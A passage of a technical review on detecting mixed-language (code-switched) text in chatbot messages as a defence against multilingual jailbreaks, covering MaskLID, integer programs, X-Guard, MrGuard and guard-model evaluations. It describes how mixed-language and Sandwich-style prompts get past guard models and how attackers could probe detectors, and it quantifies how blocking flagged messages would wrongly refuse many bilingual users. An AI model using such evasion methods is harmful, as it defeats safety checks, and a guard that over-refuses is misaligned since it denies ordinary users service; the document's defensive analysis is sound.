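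Kargaran and colleagues show how this works on a sentence from Burchell and colleagues, whose method served as the baseline. The sentence starts with eleven Turkish words, which say roughly that the night should be devoted to a lovely song that feels like a film set in a coffee shop, and ends in English with "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranks Turkish first for the whole sentence, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Albanian. English ranks fifteenth, so taking the top two languages would miss it. MaskLID masks all the Turkish words except "film", which leaves "film falling in love at a coffee shop", and at 37 bytes this is long enough for another round. OpenLID now identifies English with a probability of 99.99%, and MaskLID stops because it has found two languages.

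MaskLID can also succeed when the words of the second language are scattered through a sentence, as it did with a Turkish sentence containing "deadline", "crash" and "walking".

MaskLID fails when too little text remains after masking. In "yarın bir status yapıp işlerin üstünden geçelim" ("let's do a status tomorrow and go over the tasks"), the only English word is "status". Its six bytes are below MaskLID's minimum, so MaskLID stops and reports only Turkish. Without the minimum, the result would be worse, because OpenLID labels "status" alone as Norwegian and GlotLID labels it as Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. The English part averaged 42 bytes in the Turkish-English sentences that MaskLID with GlotLID labelled correctly, and 18 bytes in those it labelled as only Turkish. The number of letters needed to reach the minimum also varies by script, since a Latin letter without accents takes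 one byte and a Devanagari letter takes three.

With GlotLID, MaskLID found both languages in 91 of 333 Turkish-English sentences, compared with 4 for the baseline. It found both in 43 of 440 Basque-Spanish sentences, 29 of 253 Hindi-English and 22 of 712 Nepali-English. Despite these large improvements, it still missed 73% to 97% of the mixed sentences, even though the test excluded those of 40 bytes or fewer. It also wrongly detected a second language in 31 of 508 English sentences, up from 4. Raising MaskLID's minimum length to 25 bytes removed about half of these errors but cut the Turkish-English successes from 91 to 67.

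MaskLID scored much lower in the test by Hong and colleagues, labeling only 33.6% of words correctly on average. They ran it with all 2,102 of GlotLID's labels, whereas Kargaran and colleagues had limited GlotLID to about 200. With more labels, a word is more likely to be mistaken for one from an unrelated language. Its score on Chinese-English was also low, at 37.5%. MaskLID splits text into words at spaces, which Chinese doesn't use, so counting scripts should work better for that pair.

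### Choosing all the labels at once

In September 2026, Radoła and colleagues identified a weakness in MaskLID. It relies on scores for single words, but language identifiers learn from whole sentences. GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 98% for sentences and 31% for single words. Their own LiteLID, which also trained on separate words, gave it an average of 50% for single words.

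MaskLID also makes its decisions one after another and can't reverse them. In a French-Wolof sentence about birds in rice and millet fields, it assigned the French words "vraiment" and "préssion" to Wolof in the first round. The remaining French was then too short to identify. Across the test, MaskLID assigned no language to 23% of words.

Their solution is an integer linear program, which chooses whole-number values that make a total as large as possible while obeying a set of rules. Here the values are all 0 or 1:

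- *y*(ℓ, *t*) is 1 if word *t* gets language ℓ.
- *u*(ℓ) is 1 if at least one word gets language ℓ.

The identifier supplies a score *c*(ℓ, *t*) for each language and word. The program maximizes

Σ *c*(ℓ, *t*) × *y*(ℓ, *t*), with the sum over all languages and words,

subject to these constraints:

- Each word has at most one language: Σ *y*(ℓ, *t*) ≤ 1 for every word *t*, with the sum over languages.
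- The message has at most *K* languages: Σ *u*(ℓ) ≤ *K*. Here *K* is 2.
- The two sets of values agree: *u*(ℓ) ≤ Σ *y*(ℓ, *t*) ≤ *T* × *u*(ℓ) for every language ℓ, with the sum over the *T* words.

Take "Mi hermano is reading a book" with these invented scores:

| Word | Spanish | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| hermano | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| is | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| reading | 0 | 6 | 0 |
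| a | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| book | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Taking the best language for each word gives a total of 29 but uses three languages, because "mi" scores slightly higher as Italian than as Spanish. With a limit of two languages, Spanish with English totals 28, Italian with English 25, and Spanish with Italian 12, so the program chooses Spanish and English and labels "mi" as Spanish.

This version nearly always finds two languages, even in plain text. In "i think i shoud stop going for swimming now", it assigned "i" to Papiamento. Adding a language costs nothing, so one word with a slightly higher score elsewhere is enough. Radoła and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

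(1/*T*) × (*S*₁ + α × *S*₂) − *P* × (number of languages),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the total scores of the words assigned to the main and the second language. The weight α is below 1, and *P* is a penalty for each language. Suppose "is" in "My brother is reading a book" scores 4 for English and 5 for Dutch. The original program would add Dutch. If α is 0.75, the Dutch score counts as only 3.75, so "is" stays English even before the penalty.

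Two further constraints are modeled on MaskLID. A second language must have a minimum number of characters, and a word must be assigned to the main language if that language is among the ten most likely for the word. An optional limit on the number of switches didn't help and doubled the running time.

Radoła and colleagues picked three settings, one for mixed text, one for plain (single-language) text and one as a compromise. The table gives the share of sentences for which each method identified exactly the right languages, averaged over language pairs or languages. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 messages, of which 300 are mixed.

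| Method | Mixed | Plain | Mixed messages right, of 300 | Plain messages wrong, of 9,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID with MaskLID, minimum 5 | 30% | 76% | 90 | 2,328 |
| LiteLID with MaskLID, minimum 5 | 39% | 94% | 117 | 582 |
| LiteLID with MaskLID, minimum 10 | 37% | 97% | 111 | 291 |
| LiteLID with the program, mixed-text setting | 67% | 4% | 201 | 9,312 |
| LiteLID with the program, compromise | 54% | 88% | 162 | 1,164 |
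| LiteLID with the program, plain-text setting | 42% | 96% | 126 | 388 |

For a chatbot with mostly plain traffic, the program's advantage is small. Compared with MaskLID with a minimum of 10, the plain-text setting gets 15 more mixed messages right but 97 more plain ones wrong. Most of the improvement on plain text comes from LiteLID, which MaskLID can use too. MaskLID labelled 37% of plain romanized Hindi sentences correctly with GlotLID and 99% with LiteLID.

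The program is more useful for some language pairs than others. With LiteLID in both cases, changing from MaskLID to the compromise setting raised exact matches from 36% to 78% for Turkish-English and from 16% to 38% for Nepali-English, but only from 35% to 37% for French-Wolof.

It also labels more words. On mixed text, the mixed-text setting left 1.1% of words without a language, compared with 18.3% for MaskLID. Recall rose from 73% to 84%, while precision fell from 94% to 92%. At the word level, the program and MixLID both scored about 92% for Turkish-English and Indonesian-English. For Spanish-English, MixLID's accuracy was 96% and the program's F1 was 88%. The comparison with MixLID is rough because the test sentences and measures differ.

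LiteLID covers 125 languages in Latin letters, including romanized Hindi and Nepali. But software romanized the plain Hindi and Nepali test sentences in a regular way, so the 99% for Hindi is probably too high for real messages. The test also left out mixed texts under 20 characters.

### From labels to measures

Word labels can show how much a message mixes languages and how often it switches. The code-mixing index, from work by Das and Gambäck, measures the amount:

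code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − *w* / (*n* − *u*))

Here *n* is the number of words, *u* is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and numerals, and *w* is the number in the most common language. The switch rate is the number of switch points divided by the number of places where a switch could occur, *n* − *u* − 1.

| Sentence | English words | Spanish words | Index | Switch rate |
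|---|---|---|---|---|
| My brother is reading a book en la biblioteca | 6 | 3 | 33.3 | 1/8 |
| My hermano is reading his libro with mucho interest | 6 | 3 | 33.3 | 6/8 |

The index is 100 × (1 − 6/9) = 33.3 for both sentences, because it ignores word order. The switch rate distinguishes a sentence that changes language once from one that keeps going back and forth. The number of switches differs between communities. According to *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019), English-German tweets typically have one switch point, which suggests that they repeat the same content in both languages. English-Turkish tweets have the most switch points of the pairs studied.

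Labelling mistakes affect the switch rate more than the index. If a tagger mislabels one word in the middle of a nine-word English sentence, the index rises from 0 to 11.1 and the switch rate from 0 to 2/8. A switch rate of 2/8 is twice that of the first sentence in the table, which does change language. Names cause many such mistakes. The best F1 for names on the 2016 Spanish-English tweets was 64.5%, and MixLID has labels for numbers, punctuation and symbols but none for names.

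Both measures can be low even when a long message contains an important switch. If a user pastes 200 words of English and adds a ten-word instruction in Spanish, the index is 4.8 and the switch rate is 1/209. The longest run of words in the second language is therefore worth recording too. Here it is ten words, compared with three and one for the sentences in the table.

### Comparing the methods

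| Method | Cost | Languages | Shortest fragment | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script count | One lookup per character | Any pair with different scripts | One character | Misses switches within a script and flags names and links |
| Tagger for one pair | Labelled training text for that pair | Two | One word | Mislabels names and words that exist in both languages |
| CMX | About 206,000 characters per second | 100 languages, 100 permitted pairs | One word | Gives an unlisted pair the wrong languages |
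| MixLID | One pass through a small transformer | 111 language-script combinations | One word | Mislabels romanized forms it has no label for |
| MaskLID | Several runs of a fast identifier | Any pair the identifier covers | 20 bytes by default | Misses short insertions |
| Integer linear program | 0.16 to 0.31 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer | 125 languages in Latin letters | 5 or 10 characters, or no minimum | Adds a second language to plain text |

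A script count takes little enough computation to run on every message. For switches within a script, a defender who knows which two languages users mix should get the best results from a tagger trained on their messages. Otherwise, MixLID is the natural choice for the languages it covers. For romanized Hindi and Nepali, the natural choice is LiteLID with MaskLID or the program. The program takes 10 to 20 times as long as MaskLID, but removing unlikely languages reduces its running time proportionally.

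MaskLID's minimum fragment length matters more for safety than for collecting text, because a harmful prompt may have only its key words in another language, as in the test by Ifebi and colleagues. One or two short words fall below the default minimum.

The developers measured accuracy on text by people who weren't trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues came closest to an adversarial test when they randomly doubled or replaced one or two characters in each word. An early version of CMX relied too heavily on its word table and labelled only 72.1% of these words correctly. Hiding the table for a random half of the training examples made the network learn from spelling too and raised accuracy to 95.3%. But every test word contained at least one character unique to its language, so the task was fairly easy, and random errors are milder than deliberate ones.

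A defender can run a more demanding test with harmless sentences. They would take a few hundred mixed-language messages that the detector labels correctly, vary the spelling, spacing and length of the inserted text one at a time, and count how many switches the detector still finds. Making the same changes to messages in a single language would show whether unusual spelling alone triggers a false alarm.

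## Deciding what a detected switch should trigger

A change of language is weak evidence that a message is harmful, because ordinary messages that mix languages far outnumber harmful ones. With plausible figures, only about 3 in 1,000 flagged messages would be harmful. A detected switch is therefore a good reason to check the content again, for example in translation, but not to refuse an answer.

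### How often a flagged message is harmful

Imagine a service that gets 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Assume that 20% of the harmful messages and 5% of the ordinary ones mix languages. The detector catches 90% of mixed messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, a day then looks like this:

| | Harmful | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
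| Mixed | 20 | 4,995 | 5,015 |
| Mixed and flagged | 18.0 | 4,495.5 | 4,513.5 |
| Not mixed but flagged | 1.6 | 1,898.1 | 1,899.7 |
| All flagged | 19.6 | 6,393.6 | 6,413.2 |

About 20 of the 6,413 flagged messages (0.3%) are harmful. That is three times the 0.1% rate among all messages, but still very low. The detector doesn't flag the other 80 harmful messages.

Few of these assumptions can be replaced with measurements. For the 5%, the closest measurement is the 2.7% that Bush and colleagues found in messages from students in Curaçao and Aruba. That figure is based on 13 mixed messages, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4.6%, and a service with fewer multilingual users would probably see less mixing. Oh and colleagues studied how people mix languages in 335 Korean-English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, but they give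 no overall rate. The share of *harmful* messages that mix languages is still a guess.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The 1% and 17% are roughly the switching rates in Houston tweets and Hindi-English Facebook posts. The weaker detector's error rates are about those of LiteLID with MaskLID, if naming exactly the right languages counts as detection.

| Changed assumption | Flagged | Harmful among them | Share harmful |
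|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,413 | 20 | 0.31% |
| 1% of ordinary messages are mixed | 2,897 | 20 | 0.68% |
| 2.7% of ordinary messages are mixed | 4,391 | 20 | 0.45% |
| 17% of ordinary messages are mixed | 16,963 | 20 | 0.12% |
| 5% of harmful messages are mixed | 6,400 | 6 | 0.10% |
| All harmful messages are mixed | 6,484 | 90 | 1.39% |
| The detector makes no mistakes | 5,015 | 20 | 0.40% |
| The detector catches 37% and wrongly flags 3% | 4,705 | 10 | 0.21% |
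| 1,000 messages are harmful, not 100 | 6,532 | 196 | 3.00% |

The chance that a flagged message is harmful depends most on how common harmful messages are. If they were ten times as common, that chance would be about ten times as high, but unflagged messages would also be more likely to be harmful. How much a flag adds depends mainly on how much more often harmful messages mix languages than ordinary ones do. Here, 20% of harmful messages and 5% of ordinary ones mix languages, so a flag from even a perfect detector can only raise the chance of harm fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4%. If both groups mixed languages equally often, a flag would add no information, however accurate the detector. A defender should therefore find out how often their own users mix languages before paying for a better detector.

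### Block, review, translate or log

The four main responses have very different drawbacks. Assume that the guard model already stops 12 of the 20 flagged harmful messages, and that a second check on a translation catches half of the remaining 8 but wrongly stops 2% of the ordinary messages. These figures are invented too, and they exclude the guard's own false positives for simplicity.

| Response to a flag | Ordinary messages refused | Messages for people to read | Extra harmful messages stopped |
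|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 6,394 | 0 | 8 |
| Human review before answering | 0 | about 6,400 | up to 8 |
| Translate and re-check | 128 | 0 | 4 |
| Translate, re-check and review what the second check stops | 0 | about 130 | up to 4 |
| Log only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking costs almost nothing to run, but it refuses about 800 ordinary messages for each extra harmful one it stops. These refusals fall mostly on people who mix languages. At ten messages a day, someone who never mixes languages would get a wrong refusal about every five days, while someone who mixes them in 17% of their messages would get nearly two a day.

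These users would lose something they value. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, people worked on a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task as long as the bot switched predictably, but they enjoyed it less and did worse at it when the switches were random or ungrammatical.

Blocking language changes *between* messages would be even worse. When the conversations in Curaçao and Aruba moved from university life to local food and traditions, the average share of messages in Spanish or the local creole rose from 15% to 24%. A rule against changing language would therefore interfere most when people talk about their own culture. Bush and colleagues warn that treating such changes as errors would disrupt normal behaviour.

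The damage from blocking may also be hard to see in the statistics. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect a system to handle. If users respond to refusals by writing only in English, the rule blocks fewer messages and seems more accurate.

Human review avoids most wrong refusals but takes a lot of work. At 30 seconds per message, 6,400 messages take 53 hours a day, or nearly seven full-time reviewers, who must be able to read both languages. Only one message in 800 would be harmful, so reviewers can easily stop paying attention. Chatbot users also expect an answer within seconds. Reviewing messages before the chatbot answers makes bilingual users wait much longer than everyone else, while reviewing them afterwards means any harmful answer has already been sent. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that extra scrutiny and delay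 may fall mainly on communities that mix languages more.

Translating and re-checking requires one translation and one more run of the guard for about 6% of messages. Most bilingual users would notice only a slight delay. This method fails when the translator loses the word that made a message harmful, or makes a harmless message sound dangerous.

Only the guard should get the translation. The main model should get the original message, because otherwise it may answer in English when the user expected another language. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers how much it would bother them if a chatbot answered a mixed Korean-English prompt in the wrong one of the two languages. For over 92% of the prompts that mixed languages within a sentence, they rated it at least "uncomfortable", meaning they would specify the language next time or reject the answer outright.

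Logging doesn't block messages, but it helps a service estimate how often ordinary and harmful messages mix languages. If speakers of the relevant languages label about 4,000 random messages, the service can estimate the share of ordinary messages that mix languages to within about half a percentage point. The share for harmful messages is harder to measure, because a sample of messages the guard stopped would understate it if the guard misses mixed messages more often. The main burden on users is lost privacy, which the service can limit by storing only the languages, the length of each single-language run and the guard's verdict for most messages.

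For most chatbots, a sensible starting point is to log every switch, translate and re-check the flagged messages, and have people read only those the second check stops. In the example, this leaves about an hour of reading a day. The saving depends on the second check rarely stopping harmless text, which the defender has to test.

### Translating the parts with X-Guard

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard that translates a message before judging it. It works in three stages:

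1. A language detector splits the message into sentences or, where necessary, into groups of words whose size depends on the length of the text. It runs langdetect, a ready-made identifier, on each piece and compares the result with that of the piece before. Neighbouring pieces in the same language become one block.
2. English text goes straight to the classifier, and other text goes to a translation model first. If the message resembles a Sandwich Attack, the model translates the request and the harmless questions around it one by one.
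3. The classifier, a language model with 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment of the English text. It then labels the text safe or unsafe and names the type of harm.

The detector should be able to split "Mere bhai ko kitaben pasand hain. Can you suggest one for his birthday?", because the language changes at a full stop. "My brother kitab padh raha hai" is harder to split because the language changes mid-sentence. If the detector labels the whole sentence English, the Hindi words never reach the translator. Mistaking Hindi for another foreign language would do less damage, since the text would still be sent for translation.

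Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on too little harmful text to translate it well. So they took a model that could already translate 49 languages into English and trained it further on a million examples in 132 languages, made from model responses to harmful prompts.

A test of X-Guard on mixed text used 100 prompts written in the Sandwich style, half of them harmful, in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 labelled 62%. With only 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of seven to ten percentage points, so X-Guard was probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

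Accuracy also doesn't show how many harmful prompts got through. If the paper's F1 scores are averages over the two labels, each guard must have classified all 50 prompts of one kind correctly, while X-Guard got 33 of the other 50 right and Llama Guard 3 got 12. Those other 50 were probably the harmful prompts, because Llama Guard 3 also missed nearly all harmful requests surrounded by unrelated text in the MrGuard test. If so, X-Guard missed 34% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed 76%.

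Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages but none of the five in the test, so the test may measure language coverage more than how well the classifier handles mixed languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan also didn't run Llama Guard 3 on the translated parts, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from translation and how much from their classifier. The 83% can't be applied to switches within a sentence, because the prompts all follow one template with whole questions in each language.

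Translation is also X-Guard's main weakness. Its accuracy was 97.2% on 500 English texts but 70.4% on translations of those texts into 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. In one example, the translator mistranslated a reference to villagers as the Gaza Strip, but enough of the harmful intent survived for the classifier to label the text correctly.

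A guard that reads the original can do better where it knows the language. The accuracy of the two guards in the languages other than English that Llama Guard 3 supports, in percent, was:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |

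The averages are close, at 78% for X-Guard and 79% for Llama Guard 3, but the results for individual languages differ by up to 17 points. AI models chose the labels by vote, no person checked them, and X-Guard had trained on labels of the same kind, which may favour it. Even so, for a defender whose users write in French or Spanish, checking both the original and the translation is safer than checking only the translation.

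### When two versions get different decisions

A system that checks both the original and a translation needs a rule for when the two decisions differ. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested one on their Tamil-English posts. Their system keeps the decision when it is the same for both versions of a post, and otherwise sends the post to a human reviewer.

They compared this with a rule that needs only one version and sends a post to review if the detector's probability for its preferred label is below 96.5%. The results on the mixed posts were:

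| Rule | Hateful posts wrongly allowed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Review if the versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| Review if confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |

The disagreement rule cut wrong flags by more than half and raised the review rate by 5.8 points. The confidence rule prevented slightly more wrong flags, but it raised the review rate twice as much and let more hateful posts through than the original thresholds did.

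Judging from the published rates, about half of the test posts were hateful. For every 10,000 posts with that mix, the disagreement rule would prevent about 290 wrong flags and 40 wrong approvals but require 580 more reviews, or nearly two per mistake avoided.

The rule works better on harmless posts than on hateful ones. The paper's breakdown of changed decisions implies that the share of harmless mixed posts sent for review rose from about 40% to 46%, and that nearly all of the extra reviews replaced a wrong flag. For hateful posts, most of the extra reviews replaced a correct flag. The rule should therefore be more worthwhile on a platform where most posts are harmless than the overall figures indicate.

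In the same breakdown, only about 16% of the harmless posts went to review in English, so the burden was already unequal before the disagreement rule. The rule widens that gap, although a review is still better for the writer than a wrong flag.

The main obstacle is that the method needs a second version of the text. In this test, that was the original English post, which software had used to make the mixed one. A deployed system would have to create the second version by translating the message or standardizing its spelling, which takes time and introduces new errors. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't build that step or estimate the resources it would need. A poor translation would cause more disagreements and so more reviews, and it could also result in the same wrong decision for both versions.

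With a perfect translation, a system could also use only the decision on the English version. That would more than halve the reviews, but it would wrongly allow more hateful posts and flag more harmless ones. The disagreement rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds because it acts automatically only when two imperfect decisions match. A chatbot that can't make its users wait for a reviewer could send the disagreements to a larger, slower guard.

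### What guard products do with other languages

Product documentation gives more detail on how many languages a guard model covers than on how it handles the rest. *PolyGuard*, a page in the documentation of mozilla.ai, describes a guard model for 17 languages. The model outputs the categories of harm and three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Nothing in this output indicates that a message was in a language the model doesn't support, so such a message would presumably get a verdict that looks like any other.

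Lakera sells a guard against prompt attacks that it says covers more than 100 languages. Customers can choose whether the guard blocks, redacts or warns when it detects an attack, and they can reduce false positives with allow-lists and separate policies for each project. These settings apply to detected attacks, and a change of language is not in itself an attack.

Amazon warns that its filters don't work in unsupported languages. The language identifier in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails doesn't affect the verdict.

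A defender should add a separate language check that compares the languages in each message with the guard's list of supported languages and sends anything outside the list to a translator or another guard. Messages the language identifier labels "unknown" should go the same way, because treating them as English would send unfamiliar text to the guard least able to classify it. For mixtures of two supported languages, only a paired test can show whether the guard needs this support.

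### Attackers who know about the detector

The base-rate calculation holds only if attackers keep writing as they do now. If they learn that a system reacts to switches, some will write in one language instead. If none of the 100 harmful messages mixed languages, the detector would still flag about 6,400 messages a day, but only 2 of those would be harmful. A flagged message would then be less likely to be harmful than an unflagged one, and the check would burden bilingual users while catching almost no harmful messages.

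The detector could still have helped by making attackers abandon a method that worked. That helps a lot if they return to plain English, which most guards handle best, but only a little if they translate the whole prompt, because fully translated prompts have no switch to detect and caused most of the rise in harmful answers in early tests on chatbots.

Other attackers will keep mixing languages and try to hide the switches from the detector. Published error rates don't cover hidden switches, so the 90% catch rate in the calculation is less reliable for harmful messages than for ordinary ones.

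The response also affects how much an attacker can learn about the detector. If a system refuses every message with a detected switch, anyone can find the detector's limits by sending harmless sentences. Logging reveals nothing to the sender. A re-check reveals less than a block, because the sender sees a refusal only when the content fails the check, and the refusal needn't mention language.

Logs can also reveal a pattern that no single message shows, such as a user repeating a refused request in several languages. That is probably better evidence of an attack than one switch, but it isn't proof, because people also change language when a conversation goes wrong. In the study by Bush and colleagues, one student switched from Dutch to English to tell the chatbot that they hadn't understood its question, and another answered a Spanish reply with "Speak Papiamentu!" A user whom the guard has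 refused by mistake may well try again in another language, so a repeated request should lead to a closer check before any penalty.

Of the four responses, translating and re-checking should lose the least effectiveness when attackers adapt, because it checks the content and uses the switch only as a sign that the first check may have been unreliable. A service with enough resources could translate every message that isn't entirely in a language its guard handles well, whether or not it contains a switch. This would also cover messages translated entirely into a language the guard handles poorly, and a false alarm from the language detector would usually lead to an unnecessary translation instead of a refused message.

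## Training a guard model to read mixed-language text

A defender can train a guard model to give a request the same verdict in any language or mixture of languages, instead of looking for switches. In published tests, guards trained this way miss fairly few harmful mixed-language prompts, sometimes without any mixed-language prompts in their training data. The tests rarely measure how often these guards flag harmless mixed-language prompts, which matters more to most users than how often they miss harmful ones.

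### Translations, explanations and local slang

MrGuard, the guard that Yang and colleagues trained, starts from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and about 30,000 English prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Its training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, writes a short explanation for each label. It also translates 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, then judges the translations afresh. The researchers drop any translation whose new verdict differs from the original label.
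2. The guard learns from these examples to write an explanation followed by a label.
3. The guard practises on harder prompts through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For the third stage, GPT-4o mini rewrites another 2,000 prompts as a native speaker might phrase them, with slang and local places, institutions or foods. To rank these variants by difficulty, the researchers translate each one back into English and measure its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. Variants that score above 0.85 are easy, those between 0.7 and 0.85 are harder, and those below 0.7 are hardest. The guard trains on the easy ones first.

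It writes several answers to each prompt. An answer gains or loses one point for its format, one for its verdict, and up to one more depending on how clearly its explanation points to that verdict. On the harder variants, it can also earn up to a point for explaining itself in the language of the prompt. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

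Suppose three of four answers are right and earn 2.9 points each, while the fourth is wrong and earns −0.9. The average is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 1.65, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four earned the same reward, the guard would learn nothing from the prompt, which is a good reason to use harder prompts.

The third stage helped, but less than one might expect given its complexity. Without it, F1 was three to five points lower on three multilingual prompt sets. With reinforcement learning but no ordering by difficulty, F1 was one to two points lower.

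One weakness is that a variant can look difficult because its meaning has changed. Native speakers rated 100 sentences per language on the 0-to-2 scale described earlier, where 2 means that neither the label nor the meaning changed. The hardest Arabic variants averaged 1.32, so the label or the meaning had changed in at least a third of them.

None of these stages is designed to create mixed-language prompts, yet MrGuard classifies them well. The table gives its F1 and the share of harmful prompts it missed, estimated from F1 as before.

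| Change to the prompt | Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English mixed with another language | MultiJail | 98.22 | 96.68 | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| English mixed with another language | XSafety | 92.71 | 91.51 | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| Harmless Vietnamese questions around it | MultiJail | 96.50 | 92.37 | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Harmless Vietnamese questions around it | XSafety | 93.48 | 81.13 | 12.2% | 31.7% |

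On MultiJail, F1 fell by 1.5 and 4.1 points, but the share of missed prompts roughly doubled both times. The last row is the most worrying because the guard missed almost a third of the harmful prompts. GuardReasoner, which was trained only on English, lost less F1 in that test (7.4 points against 12.4), although its final score was lower. It writes an explanation before its verdict, so explanations may protect a guard as much as multilingual training does.

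Neither test set contains harmless prompts, so these scores don't measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues also used two sets that include harmless prompts, but neither contains mixed-language text, and both define "safe" strictly. In one, a prompt counted as unsafe if its average toxicity rating was above 1, the lowest possible rating. Such a rule does little to lower the score of a guard that flags too many prompts.

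### One prompt in three written forms

The classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained for Bangla is much smaller, with 237 million parameters. It is an encoder, a model that reads text and returns a label rather than generating text. The researchers started from MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages whose earlier training included translated and romanized text. They then trained it on 7,172 prompts, each in the same three forms as the test prompts, for a total of 21,516 texts. They kept all three forms of each prompt together in either the training set or the test set.

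On mixed text, the classifier scored 88.3 in macro-F1 over its four labels and called 1.0% of the unsafe prompts safe. The three existing guards in the same test passed between 32% and 60%. To find out which forms mattered, Kabir and colleagues also trained versions on one form at a time. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on romanized |
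|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Most of what the classifier learned from Bangla script carried over to mixed text, and mixed training examples closed the remaining gap of about ten points. Almost nothing carried over to romanized text, so a team with a limited budget should collect romanized examples first.

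The same word-swapping software made the mixed-language prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that software. The test doesn't show that it handles mixed text written by people, or English mixed into romanized Bangla, equally well.

### Do the product complaints explain the result?

The safe half of the test set is also much too easy. Of its 698 prompts, 576 are product complaints that the researchers made from ten or so fixed templates, and about 2,300 more like them were available for training and tuning. A classifier could learn to label product complaints safe and everything else unsafe.

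A program that classified text by topic alone would have an unsafe-as-safe rate of 0% and an F1 of 90.4% on the "safe" label, so the classifier's unsafe-as-safe rate of 1.0% is less impressive than it looks. But the classifier's F1 on that label was 97.8% for mixed-language text, so it must have learned more than the topic.

The results by source help show how much more. The accuracy columns cover mixed-language text and count only exact matches with one of the four labels.

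| Source | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Classifier | Average of six language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product complaints | 576 | 0 | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| LinguaSafe | 88 | 594 | 79.5% | 33.7% |
| XSafety | 0 | 520 | 91.9% | 16.9% |
| BanglaSafe | 0 | 108 | 82.4% | 10.5% |
| IndicSafe | 34 | 66 | 94.0% | 47.8% |
| MultiJail | 0 | 63 | 84.1% | 16.1% |

Kabir and colleagues observe that every system does well on the complaints and that the errors come from the other sources. They use the breakdown to argue that their classifier recognises local harms that language models miss, since BanglaSafe draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. They don't ask whether the complaints inflate their own scores.

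Leaving out the complaints lowers accuracy on mixed text from 89.4% to about 85% for the classifier and from 46.7% to 26% for the language models, so the classifier's lead grows. That lead is partly unfair because the labels follow fixed rules for each source. The classifier was trained on thousands of examples of those rules, while the language models were given only the names of the four labels.

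The complaints make the classifier's overall false positive rate much lower. The paper gives this rate for nine other systems but not for its own classifier. The published scores imply that the classifier flagged about 17 safe prompts in mixed form, or 2.4% of all the safe prompts, the same rate as PolyGuard. Since it got every complaint right, all 17 must be among the other 122 safe prompts, where the false positive rate is therefore 14%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 21%. Mixing doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same calculation gives about 14% for Bangla script and 19% for romanized text.

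A better test would include harmful requests about shopping, such as refund fraud, and many more harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built something similar for a Russian and English guard. Where they could, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. They also disguised prompts of both kinds, for example by transliterating them or typing them in the wrong keyboard layout.

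On the paired Russian test prompts, disguising the text raised the share of harmful prompts missed from 4.1% to 12.3% and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 5.3% to 13.9%. The team repeatedly changed the training data, but reducing one kind of error kept increasing the other. They did not test mixed languages, but their results are a good reason to distrust any guard when only its rate of catching attacks is reported.

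### Matching against stored English examples

A guard can also work without training. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that compares each new message with 13,811 stored English jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

The comparison uses a multilingual embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, even in different languages. "My brother is reading a book" and "Mi hermano está leyendo un libro", for instance, should end up close together. If *f*(*x*) is the list for a new message and *C* is the set of stored lists, all scaled to length 1, the score is

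*s*(*x*) = max *f*(*x*) · *c*, over all *c* in *C*

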